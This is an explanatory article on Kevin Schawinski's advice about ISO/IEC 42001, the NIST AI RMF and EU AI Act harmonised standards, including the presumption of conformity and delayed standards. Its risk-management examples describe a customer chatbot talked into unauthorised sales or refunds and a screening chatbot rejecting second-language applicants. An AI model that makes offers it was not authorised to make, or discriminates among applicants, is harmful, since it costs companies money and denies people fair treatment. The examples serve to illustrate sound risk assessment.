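# Kevin Schawinski on AI standards: ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's harmonised standards

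## Who Kevin Schawinski is, and how a technical standard gains legal force

Kevin Schawinski, born in Zurich in 1981, is an astrophysicist who left research to run Modulos, a Swiss company that sells software for governing artificial intelligence. He speaks and writes mostly about the EU AI Act, the European Union's product-safety law for AI, in force since 1 August 2024. He advises companies to prepare for it by building on technical standards before every detail of the law is settled. A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to do something, in terms an auditor can check.

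His argument relies on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation; the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST AI RMF); and the European standards that the European Commission has requested for the AI Act. Even if a company follows all of them, only the European standards change its position before a European regulator, because of a legal mechanism called the presumption of conformity.

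### From galaxies to "a regulated product"

Schawinski became known for Galaxy Zoo. According to Weber (2017), in *The physics of everything*, he was a 26-year-old doctoral student at Oxford with a million galaxies to inspect, and he recruited a few hundred thousand volunteers to do it. His biography at Modulos also lists Yale, NASA and ETH Zurich, and credits him with pioneering machine learning in astrophysics. He was professor of astronomy at ETH until 2018, according to Schweizer Monat's *USA, China, EU*, and The Org's directory entry, *Kevin Schawinski*, lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Modulos from that year.

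In Fiddler's October 2024 webinar *What the EU AI Act Really Means with Kevin Schawinski*, he recalled that Modulos looked for methods to help people build better models before it turned to compliance. About three years earlier, he and his colleagues had read an early draft of the AI Act and tried to work out what it would imply if it became law. They saw "a fantastic opportunity" to build for an era in which AI is "a regulated product", which led them to build the company's governance platform. When the European Parliament approved the Act, Modulos (2024) quoted him on the "fundamental shift from best practice guidelines to legally binding requirements" that the company's market depends on.

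He is also an expert in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint committee of two European standards bodies that writes the standards for the AI Act, according to Modulos' product page *EU AI Act compliance, one AI system at a time*. He sits in two of the five working groups listed in the committee's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, group 3 on engineering aspects and group 4 on foundational and societal aspects. The same product page offers software that breaks the Act's articles into controls (specific measures, each with an owner and evidence), so he helps write the kind of document that his company's customers need to follow.

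Schawinski's committee work gives him a close knowledge of how these texts are written, which few commentators on the Act have. It also limits what he can share, because confidentiality rules forbid experts to reveal working drafts or ongoing discussions. His public remarks are therefore his own views, not reports from the committee. He also earns money when companies decide to start early. His advice to do so may still be right, but readers have reason to check it against texts that Modulos did not write.

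Outsiders have trouble doing this kind of check for JTC 21 as a whole. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the public cannot find out who the experts work for, and that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had informed the group in August 2025 that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Modulos, which is not one of the large companies, itself publishes Schawinski's membership as a credential, but there is no official list of affiliations to check it against.

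### The Act as product-safety law

Schawinski compares the Act's reach beyond Europe to that of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and its structure to that of the rules on medical devices, which he says many of the Act's writers had worked on before. He says that when someone trying to understand the Act pictures the steps needed to bring an X-ray machine or an insulin pump to market, "a lot of things fall into place".

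Schawinski says two decisions shaped the AI Act, neither of them obvious at the time. Lawmakers chose to regulate products that contain AI rather than the technology itself. The Act sets no limit on the layers in a neural network, and a simple statistical model can fall under it as easily as the latest language model. Lawmakers also made the duties grow with the risk of the use, so they are heavier for a model that decides who gets credit than for the same model sorting spam. The company that makes a product is therefore responsible for the components in it. A toy maker, he told Fiddler's audience, cannot put in a component without knowing what it is, and a bank cannot build on a pre-trained model that it "got from somewhere".

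The official text supports much of this product-safety reading, which is a good guide to how the law works. Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places the rules for high-risk AI systems within the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product law. High-risk systems, which are subject to the Act's heaviest duties, are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as credit scoring, or built into certain regulated products. But alongside health and safety, recitals 1 and 8 list fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, about which an insulin pump raises few questions. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call the law a "medley" of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and warn that it may deliver too little of either. Schawinski himself praised the Act's "rights-centric approach" in March 2024, so he does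 not seem to think the product-safety reading is complete.

He overstated the Act's scope when he told the webinar that even an if-then-else statement could count as AI under the new definitions. Recital 12 excludes systems that run only on rules written by people. The Act also regulates some technology directly, through separate duties for general-purpose AI models that apply whatever product the models end up in.

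The product-safety reading matters because EU product laws leave technical detail to standards. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that such laws have set only "essential requirements" since 1985. Schawinski paraphrased the law as requiring training data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people affected, and said that a data scientist who reads this still does not know what to do in practice.

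### From a legal requirement to a citation

Article 9 of the Act illustrates the gap. A provider, meaning the organisation that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market under its own name, must reduce the system's risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". In a guide to the process, updated in 2025, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) say a standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, who should make that judgement, which techniques can estimate the remaining risk, and which hazards any competent practitioner ought to know. They expect a standard for AI mostly to prescribe a process that still needs expert judgement, because AI is too varied and too new for numerical limits like the laboratory-tested ones for lead in food.

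The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request to fill such gaps. Under Article 40(2), it must do so "without undue delay" for all the requirements on high-risk systems, after consulting the member states' AI Board and other interested parties. The bodies can refuse but rarely do. The Commission issued a request for the AI Act in 2023, before the law was final, and a revised one in 2025. Its FAQ on the subject lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

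JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Its experts come through the national standards bodies of more than 20 countries, and CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. A code of conduct requires them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even when that conflicts with their employers' wishes. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. Commission officials attend as observers, and there were seven at the time of the reply to the Ombudsman. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not write the text.

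The finished draft goes to the national standards bodies for comment, a stage called the enquiry. Each body collects comments in its own country and sends them back, and the comments often contradict one another. The working group can look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk a "no" vote from that country, or drop the disputed passage. Pouget and colleagues note that if a passage is dropped, the standard may no longer cover everything the Commission asked for, which has legal consequences later. After the enquiry, the national bodies vote. If they accept the text, CEN and CENELEC publish it, and companies can usually buy a copy.

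At this point the document is a European standard with no special force under the AI Act. The Commission must still assess whether it satisfies the request and gives the level of protection the law requires. Outside consultants help with this review in other fields, but the Commission chose to use its own staff for the AI Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials rehearsed by reviewing all the existing drafts. The Commission cannot rewrite the technical content, so its influence comes from advising during the drafting and being able to withhold approval at the end.

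If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Bisconti and Galisai write that the legal effect comes from this citation and "does not come from the standard itself". The first standard cited under the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October 2026.

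Even after a standard written by a private committee has been cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it falls short of the law. The Commission must then decide whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice required the Commission to carry out "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

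### What Article 40(1) gives, and where it stops

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* reproduces the rule as it stands after the amendments of July 2026. A high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard, or to part of one, "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements for such systems. A parallel clause does the same for general-purpose models. The sentence ends with a limit: the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

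Suppose the Commission cites only a standard on logging. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's record-keeping requirement, so an authority that doubts the system's logs has to show what is wrong with them, and the provider does not have to justify its method from scratch. For human oversight, the provider must still show, from the text of the law, that it complies. If the working group dropped a disputed passage on logging during the enquiry, the presumption does not cover what that passage addressed either.

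Each cited standard comes with an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act, so a company can see what the presumption of conformity covers. Bisconti and Galisai call this mapping "a contract with the presumption of conformity". Where the mapping is vague, the protection weakens and the risk of litigation grows. A provider that claims to be covered because it "follows the standard" should therefore be able to name the clause and the matching article of the Act.

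The presumption can also be rebutted. The Commission told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant", which sounds final, but it writes in its FAQ that the burden of proof shifts to public authorities "to disprove conformity". The FAQ is closer to the ordinary meaning of a presumption. Manufacturers must still comply with the law, and a system that does harm can turn out to break it even though its maker followed the standard.

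The presumption arises by law when a system conforms to the cited standard, and the provider needs evidence of that conformity if an authority asks. It doesn't come with a certificate, which is a document an auditor issues after an inspection to attest that an organisation or product met a given text on a given date. Even with the presumption, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale. The provider or an outside body carries out this check, depending on the case, and it must be documented. Fiddler's guest compared it to an audit, with registration and a good deal of bureaucracy attached. A cited standard makes the assessment easier because provider and assessor work from the same agreed method.

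The standards are voluntary. A provider may devise its own way of meeting the Act, but must then prove that it is good enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 law amending the Act, describes standards as "technical solutions" for meeting the Act's obligations and blames the standards' late arrival for part of the burden on companies.

### Three kinds of document

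Companies tend to meet these texts together, on one list of "AI frameworks", where they look interchangeable. Under the AI Act they are not.

| | Issuer | Can a company get a certificate? | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| European harmonised standard, such as EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | The presumption does not depend on one | Presumption of conformity once cited, for the requirements it covers |
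| International management standard: ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | Yes, from an outside auditor | No presumption |
| Voluntary US guidance: NIST AI RMF | NIST, a US government agency | No, NIST certifies nobody against it | No presumption |

The division between the first two rows can change. European bodies prefer to build on international standards and can adopt one in full as a European standard, which the European Commission could then cite. But the Commission asked for a new text for quality management, explaining that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 "are not aligned with the quality management system" that the Act requires. Modulos now also tells its customers that the international standard is "not a substitute" for the European one.

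## 2024: ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard that was ready

Schawinski made his fullest case for ISO/IEC 42001 in the October 2024 webinar with Krishna Gade, who runs Fiddler, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI models. The AI Act had been in force for two months. By Schawinski's count, companies had 22 months left before its rules for high-risk systems applied, but the European standards that would spell out those rules were still drafts. ISO/IEC 42001 was finished, and he thought companies could start with it.

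### No thresholds in the law

Gade's customers in regulated industries kept asking him which thresholds their models had to meet, so he asked Schawinski whether the Act would set any, such as a maximum rate of hallucination. "I wish there was a nice appendix to the AI Act," Schawinski replied, one that gave numbers for all those questions. Since there is none, he advised companies to choose their own limits and write down how they chose them. A company might cap a fairness metric at some value because its tests supported it, or because it sounded reasonable. He expected the company to do well "in most cases" if challenged, provided it maintained a risk management system, monitored the metric and adapted when the model drifted. He linked this advice to the lack of court decisions so far, and expected particular industries to develop their own standards.

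Even choosing the metric can be hard. Schawinski described customers who wanted to "make the model fair" but had to decide whether they meant equality of opportunity or equality of outcome. He said nothing in Europe guided that choice. The United States was the only country he knew of with a usable number. Courts there have long applied the doctrine of disparate impact, which compares how a practice affects different groups.

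The Act's rules on fines, in Article 99, give his good-faith argument some support. Modulos lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Small companies face the lower of the two figures. But authorities must consider how a breach came about. The factors in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* include whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what the company did to limit the harm. *CHAPTER XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's reproduction of the same chapter, also includes the company's degree of responsibility, given the "technical and organisational measures" it had in place. A company with a well-kept risk file can offer evidence on each of these points.

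Schawinski's assurance that a company acting in good faith would "be fine" is too broad. If a company has already broken the law, good faith can reduce its fine or persuade an authority not to impose one, but it doesn't make the system compliant or keep it on sale. Schawinski himself warned later in the conversation that a company that misjudged its risk category might see its product "taken off the market for six months or a year".

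He was also too relaxed about how a company may choose its limits. Later the same month, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief in which researchers and officials set out their own expectations for the coming European standards. They agreed with Schawinski that a standard might not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, but they wanted providers to show that the thresholds they chose were "demonstrably appropriate and effective" for the Act's purposes.

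### What ISO/IEC 42001 contains

Schawinski proposed a documented process to make up for the missing numbers, and ISO/IEC 42001 describes one. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. He compared it to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, the certificate and the audit report that business customers request as proof that a software supplier takes information security seriously. ISO/IEC 42001 serves the same purpose for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI.

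The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), cited here in its final draft. Under clause 4, the organisation determines which laws apply to it, whether it develops AI or only uses it, who has a stake in the outcome, and which of its activities the system will cover. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 6 covers planning, in which the organisation assesses its risks, decides how to treat them and sets objectives. Clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents, and under clause 8 the organisation carries out its plans. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews. Under clause 10, the organisation must correct failures and remove their causes. Other ISO management standards have the same clause numbers and much of the same text, so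 a company certified for information security already knows the layout.

Clause 6 also calls for an AI system impact assessment, separate from the risk assessment. The draft defines it as a "formal, documented process" for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. A company could find that a tool poses little risk to its own plans and still have to record that the tool might treat some users badly.

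Annex A lists reference controls for matters such as the AI policy, the assignment of roles, data, monitoring and supplier contracts, and Annex B explains how to implement them. One control requires a documented deployment plan and a check, before release, that the system meets its requirements. An organisation can leave out controls it doesn't need and add its own. It must draw up a statement of applicability, a document that lists every control it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and left out. This lets a bank and a ten-person start-up follow the same standard, and the auditor can check what each company does against its list.

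Schawinski said ISO standards set out the steps to follow and do not specify target scores, such as a value for equalized odds, a fairness measure that compares a model's error rates across groups. He thought clarity on such numbers was "years out". ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves data quality to the company, defining good data as data that meet "the organization's data requirements for a specific context". He pointed out that the standard, unlike the EU AI Act, has no list of high-risk sectors, so each organisation must judge how risky its own systems are.

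### The chatbot that sold the company for a dollar

Schawinski illustrated the process with a customer chatbot. Its makers list what could go wrong. It might insult people, leak personal data, or accidentally sell the company for a dollar. They decide that the sale "would be really bad", look for a technical way to prevent it, and check how well that works.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the team would first enter the risk in its risk assessment and estimate its likelihood and consequences. A court is unlikely to enforce the sale of a whole company for a dollar. But a customer who can talk the bot into that sale can also talk it into a refund or a discount, which is far more likely and might cost real money. The team would then compare treatments. It could add a guardrail that filters out any message offering a price or a contract, remove the bot's access to the ordering system, or require staff to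 approve every offer. It would list the chosen controls in the statement of applicability. In the impact assessment, the team would consider the customer, who may have relied on a promise that the company now refuses to keep.

Once the bot is live, someone has to read the logs and test the filter. Schawinski said the risk at this point is mitigated, "not eliminated", and that models start misbehaving after some time. If a new version of the underlying language model phrases offers in a way the filter misses, the team goes back to the assessment. An auditor can check that the company took each of these steps and kept the records, but the company decides whether one bad offer in ten thousand conversations is acceptable.

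### Certificates and the companies that want them

A company that wants a certificate sets up the management system, has a first audit, runs the system for a while, and then has a second audit. Auditors mainly check whether the documents and plans are ready in the first audit and whether people follow them in the second. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the certificate is valid for three years, with a yearly surveillance audit that takes about a third as long as the original audit.

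Schawinski told Gade that companies could get certified "today", and some soon did. On 16 October 2024, the British standards body BSI announced its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for KPMG Australia (BSI, 2024). Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed in November with an accredited certificate for four AI services. Schawinski had also said that nobody had yet done the yearly review for this standard. AWS completed one in November 2025, with no findings.

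The ISO/IEC 42001 certificates issued in 2024 were genuine, but auditors did not yet have common rules written for this kind of audit. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, came out only in July 2025. It covers such things as how long an audit should take.

Start-ups told Schawinski they feared the cost of compliance, and some American ones were thinking of avoiding the EU market. He urged them to see a certificate as a competitive advantage, because large customers would soon ask for it. He said several large technology companies had already told their vendors to produce one "ASAP or be dropped". Schawinski agreed when Gade suggested that a certificate was an "enabler" for business, and both men sell products to companies that take this view.

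He named none of the buyers, but Microsoft had changed its rules for suppliers shortly before, on 23 September. *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024), by the audit firm Schellman, describes the changes. Microsoft added 18 requirements for suppliers whose services involve AI, and would issue no new purchase orders to them until they complied. A supplier could submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of an independent assessment of those requirements, but the certificate was compulsory if its AI had what Microsoft called a "sensitive use". "Certified or dropped" was thus true of some Microsoft suppliers, while others could qualify through the independent assessment.

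The demand continued, and by March 2026 Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) required all suppliers of AI systems to provide independent assurance, through either an assessment against Microsoft's own AI rules or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Schellman noted that this version extended the requirement to suppliers that deploy AI systems as well as those that publish them. Microsoft's own rules required red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but Schellman found no specific requirement for it in ISO/IEC 42001.

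It is harder to tell how many other buyers have done the same. GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) presents ISO's survey of certificates for 2024, which counted 96,709 for information security and had no entry for ISO/IEC 42001. Schawinski was right that some large buyers had begun to ask for the certificate, but no figures yet support his prediction that enterprises in general would request it first, as they had requested SOC 2.

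### What CertX certified

On 15 July 2024, Modulos announced that the Swiss auditor CertX had assessed its platform as conforming to ISO/IEC 42001, making it the first AI governance platform to achieve this (Modulos, 2024). Schawinski said the assessment "validates our efforts to build a platform that fosters trust". The company calls the result a "product conformity certification" in *Leading the Future of AI Governance with Integrity and Responsibility*.

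This differs from what KPMG Australia and AWS obtained. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation, whose managers must adopt a policy and whose staff must be competent. Software has neither managers nor staff, but an assessor can examine whether a platform provides what a customer needs to follow the standard, such as a place to record risks, assign controls and store audit evidence. The customer's use of the platform has to be assessed separately, just as a company with good bookkeeping software still needs its books audited. The AI company Xayn, which according to Modulos used the platform to prepare for certification, still had to bring its own management system up to the standard.

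A buyer who reads "certified solution" in the July announcement could easily miss that the certificate does not pass from the platform to its users, or show that any AI system they build is safe or lawful. There is also some reason to ask how independent the assessor, CertX, is of the company. Modulos' *Meet the Criteria of ISO/IEC 42001* lists CertX under the heading "Trusted by", which may mean that it is a customer or a partner.

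### The "political question"

Near the middle of the webinar, Schawinski himself raised the question of whether an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would satisfy the AI Act. He called it "a political question" and said nobody could answer it yet.

The law firm DLA Piper had been more confident than Schawinski. In *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (January 2024), it expected the European standards bodies to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and the standard to gain harmonised status as a result. Schawinski's caution was wiser, but there were already signs that the standard did not fit the Act. The Joint Research Centre brief that called it "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act" cited a webinar that the Commission's AI Office had held on 30 May 2024, four months before he spoke.

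The European Commission has since given the same answer itself, in its *General FAQ*. It says it requested a separate standard because ISO/IEC 42001 does not match the quality management system in Article 17 of the Act, the set of documented procedures that every provider of a high-risk system must have. "Political" is therefore only partly accurate. The Commission does decide which standards to cite, but it objects to what the text of ISO/IEC 42001 covers.

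The difference is clearest in how each defines risk. In ISO/IEC's draft, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, so unexpectedly high sales would count. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. According to the Joint Research Centre brief, international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the Act must put the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals first. Schawinski's example of a chatbot that sells the company for a dollar is a risk to the organisation.

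Suppose the same company adapts the chatbot to screen job applicants, a use that the Act treats as high-risk, and the chatbot rejects qualified people because they write in a second language. The company may fill every vacancy on time and not notice the problem, while those applicants lose a fair chance at a job. A company with a good ISO/IEC 42001 system might well catch this, since the impact assessment covers effects on individuals. But the company sets its own objectives and selects its own controls, and its certificate covers how it manages AI in general. Before putting this particular screening tool on the market, the company must show that the tool itself meets the Act's requirements.

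| | AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 | Quality management system under Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has one | Any organisation that chooses to | Every provider of a high-risk AI system |
| Purpose | Responsible AI, in line with the organisation's own objectives | Compliance of each high-risk system with the Act |
| Content | The organisation selects controls and justifies its choices | The provider must cover the thirteen elements in the law |
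| After release | The organisation reviews its own performance | The provider monitors each system in use and reports serious incidents to the authorities |

Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, three specialists at BSI, which audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001, found in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (July 2026) that ISO/IEC 42001 offers nothing for three things Article 17 of the Act demands: a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities. If the failure of an AI system leads to a death, ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to find the cause and correct it. The Act also requires the provider to report to the authorities, within ten days according to Modulos' *Your ISO 42001 Certification Won't Make Your AI System Compliant* (2026). Naderi and colleagues did see a high degree of overlap between ISO/IEC 42001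 and EN 18286, the European standard written for Article 17, on leadership, planning, staff skills and internal audits. A company that followed Schawinski's advice in 2024 had therefore built the general part of what the Act requires, but still lacked the part specific to each product.

Modulos has since said this more bluntly than its chief executive did. The same unsigned article, from February 2026, calls relying on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the AI Act a "category error". But on its sales page about the standard, Modulos tells customers that the European bodies are developing their standards for the Act "building on ISO 42001", which suggests that the two are closer than the Commission considers them to be.

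CEN added to the confusion on 13 March 2026 by approving ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. DLA Piper had foreseen the approval. But approval alone does not make the standard a harmonised one under the Act, which requires a Commission request, or give it a presumption of conformity, which requires a citation. The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) adopts the international text "without any modification", so every mismatch the Commission had found remains. Its table of contents lists Annexes A to D, none of which matches its clauses to articles of the Act. CEN's approval does oblige its members' national standards bodies, including those of Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, where the AI Act is not the law, to publish or endorse the text by September 2026.

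## 2025 to spring 2026: late European standards and the advice not to wait

In 2024 Schawinski told companies not to wait for the European standards, which then missed their 2025 deadline. By early 2026 companies did not know whether the high-risk duties would still start that August. Modulos repeated its advice to begin anyway. In March it recommended starting with ISO/IEC 42001, and in April it recommended starting with the NIST AI RMF.

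### Why the standards were late

The Commission's first request, in May 2023, gave the standards bodies about 23 months, until 30 April 2025. European standards take a median of 28.5 months from request to completion, according to Kilian, Jäck and Ebel's *European AI Standards* (2025), and JTC 21 could reuse less international work than usual. The Commission issued a revised request in June 2025. Kilian and colleagues had expected it to move the deadline to August 2025 and doubted that JTC 21 would meet even that. They were right to doubt this, since the first of the requested drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment only in the autumn.

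JTC 21 had more than 300 experts, but Commission officials told its November 2025 meeting that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A presentation in a Council of the EU document suggests that one reason was that many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards. AI is also hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a standard relies on tests that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results, while an AI model can give different outputs for the same input. In December 2025 the group writing the risk management standard was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. The cybersecurity group was rewriting its text after the Commission listed the improvements it needed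 to qualify as a harmonised standard.

CEN and CENELEC had by then taken unusual steps to speed up the standards. On 30 September they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts, and decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

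If the vote is skipped, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A standard could therefore be published with a real gap that a country had already pointed out. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that several committee members warned the acceleration measures could undermine consensus.

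### The Digital Omnibus moves the dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The duties would apply by December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and by August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The Commission could bring either date forward once the standards were ready.

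Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, saw a perverse incentive in this. She wrote in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that a company would now do its best to delay the standards further. She also thought standards were getting too much of the blame. Many member states had not yet set up the authorities that enforce the Act. The law needs those authorities, but standards are "not legally necessary for it to apply".

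Parliament and the Council dropped the link and fixed the dates. The Annex III duties moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows, and the Annex I duties moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Negotiations collapsed on 28 April after twelve hours, according to Casovan in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, and the negotiators reached a deal only on 7 May. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

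### The panel of 11 March 2026

While the Omnibus was still undecided, Schawinski hosted an online panel about it with Caroli, the technology lawyer Peter Hense, and Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN. Modulos' summary of the event, *The EU AI Omnibus* (2026), describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "your best starting point" whatever Brussels decides, and "wait and see" as "the highest-risk strategy of all". Modulos presents these as points the panel covered and doesn't attribute them to a speaker, so they don't show what Schawinski himself said. He made a similar argument in an article he signed for Modulos, telling institutions they could move before or after their regulator started asking questions they couldn't answer.

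The advice was prudent in March. The August deadline was still law, and a company that had stopped preparing would have had less than five months left if the negotiations failed. But the companies that waited got sixteen more months for Annex III systems. In July, Modulos wrote in *EU AI Act Omnibus Published* (2026) that through 2025 the risky position had been "building against deadlines that might shift", and that deferring work was the risk from then on. That is hard to reconcile with its warning in March, when the deadlines could still shift.

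The Omnibus also changed the value of some early compliance work. It removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk requirements, and the Commission will write equivalent rules into machinery law. A machine maker that had built its compliance file around the Act's articles may have to rearrange it. Small and medium-sized companies gained access to a simplified quality management system, so some may have built more than they needed. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III did not change, so a company that had inventoried and classified its AI systems could keep that work.

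The panel also discussed an exemption in Article 111 that Modulos called "a loophole worth understanding". High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A provider with a stable product may therefore lose little by waiting, but one that expects to redesign its product in 2028 cannot count on the exemption.

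### What companies said they could not do

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, took the opposite view to the panel a month earlier. In *AI omnibus* (2026), it argued that compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, official guidance and working authorities, and asked for a separate, faster law to postpone the duties. The German industry association Bitkom asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*.

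Kilian and colleagues provide the best evidence for this complaint. They interviewed 23 European organisations with 5 to about 4,000 staff. These included the model developer Mistral, the defence company Helsing, and Xayn, which had used Modulos' platform. At the time, the Commission seemed likely to cite the standards in early 2026, which would have left companies about six months to apply them before August. Organisations with experience of similar rules said they needed at least twelve months.

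Some companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20% of management's time. A medical technology company put certification alone at more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported yearly costs of €200,000 to €300,000. These are mostly forecasts by companies that had reason to want lighter rules. Kilian runs CertifAI, an AI testing company, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he has interests on both sides.

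One manufacturer in the study could document how it had developed its AI system but did not know which methods of validating its performance an assessor would accept. This supports part of Schawinski's advice. A company can assign responsibilities, list its systems and record its decisions without a European standard. Growing start-ups in several high-risk industries had begun to align with the expected standards in mid-2023. But a company may have to repeat expensive tests if the standard later prescribes a different method. Early-stage start-ups, which had the least money for repeating work, found it hardest to plan.

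### Complying without a cited standard

The Act allows a provider to comply before any standard exists. Every high-risk system needs technical documentation. If the provider has applied no cited standard, Annex IV, point 7, requires that documentation to describe in detail the solutions the provider adopted to meet the Act's requirements, and to list any other relevant standards and specifications it used. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF can appear on that list, where they help to explain the provider's method.

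Under Article 41, the Commission may write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline or if their standards do too little to protect fundamental rights. It cannot use this power if it expects to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. A system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. A provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

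For most listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers carry out their own conformity assessment whether or not a standard exists. The exception, in Article 43(1), is biometrics, such as systems that identify people by their faces or infer their emotions. Providers of these systems may assess themselves only if they have applied cited standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. AI in Annex I products generally follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law.

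DIGITALEUROPE's "not realistically possible" is therefore a claim about practical difficulty. The provider of a recruitment tool could lawfully describe its own tests for bias but could not know in advance whether an authority would accept them. Kilian and colleagues warn of a "negative conformity presumption", meaning that authorities may come to distrust any company that does not follow the standards.

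### Who should decide what is fair

Another objection would remain even if every standard had arrived on time. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that standards can't certify respect for fundamental rights, because whether a system discriminates unlawfully depends on the circumstances and is for a judge to decide. They add that standards bodies are private, draw heavily on industry and lack expertise in rights.

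Gornet and Maxwell's main example is fairness. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly rejects 1% of people in each of four groups and 16% in a fifth, while a second system wrongly rejects 4% in all five. If the groups are the same size, both systems have an average error of 4%, and a standard that measures the average would rate them equally fair. A standard that compares the best-served group with the worst-served would rate the second system fairer, although Gornet and Maxwell note that such a measure can vary widely with small changes in the test. This seemingly technical choice of measure determines whether the fifth group's higher error rate shows up in the results.

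They still see a role for standards, which can define the available measures, prescribe how to test and report them, and describe how to run a risk assessment. But they think a standard should not specify which definition of fairness applies or how much unfairness is acceptable.

In a partial reply, Bisconti and Galisai agree that general AI standards should not contain thresholds, but propose that sector-specific standards set them. A medical standard could, for example, require a diagnostic tool to detect a minimum share of cases. This works well for error rates that doctors already know how to judge. It is less convincing for discrimination, because a banking committee has no more authority than JTC 21 to decide how much discrimination is tolerable. The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard or replace it with common specifications, so a public institution, though not a court, controls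 the outcome.

The objection directly concerns Schawinski, who sits in JTC 21's group on foundational and societal aspects. He told Fiddler's audience in 2024 that nothing in Europe guided the choice between definitions of fairness. If Gornet and Maxwell are right, no harmonised standard should make that choice. Companies would then have a reason not to wait for one, since they would have to choose a definition and defend it anyway.

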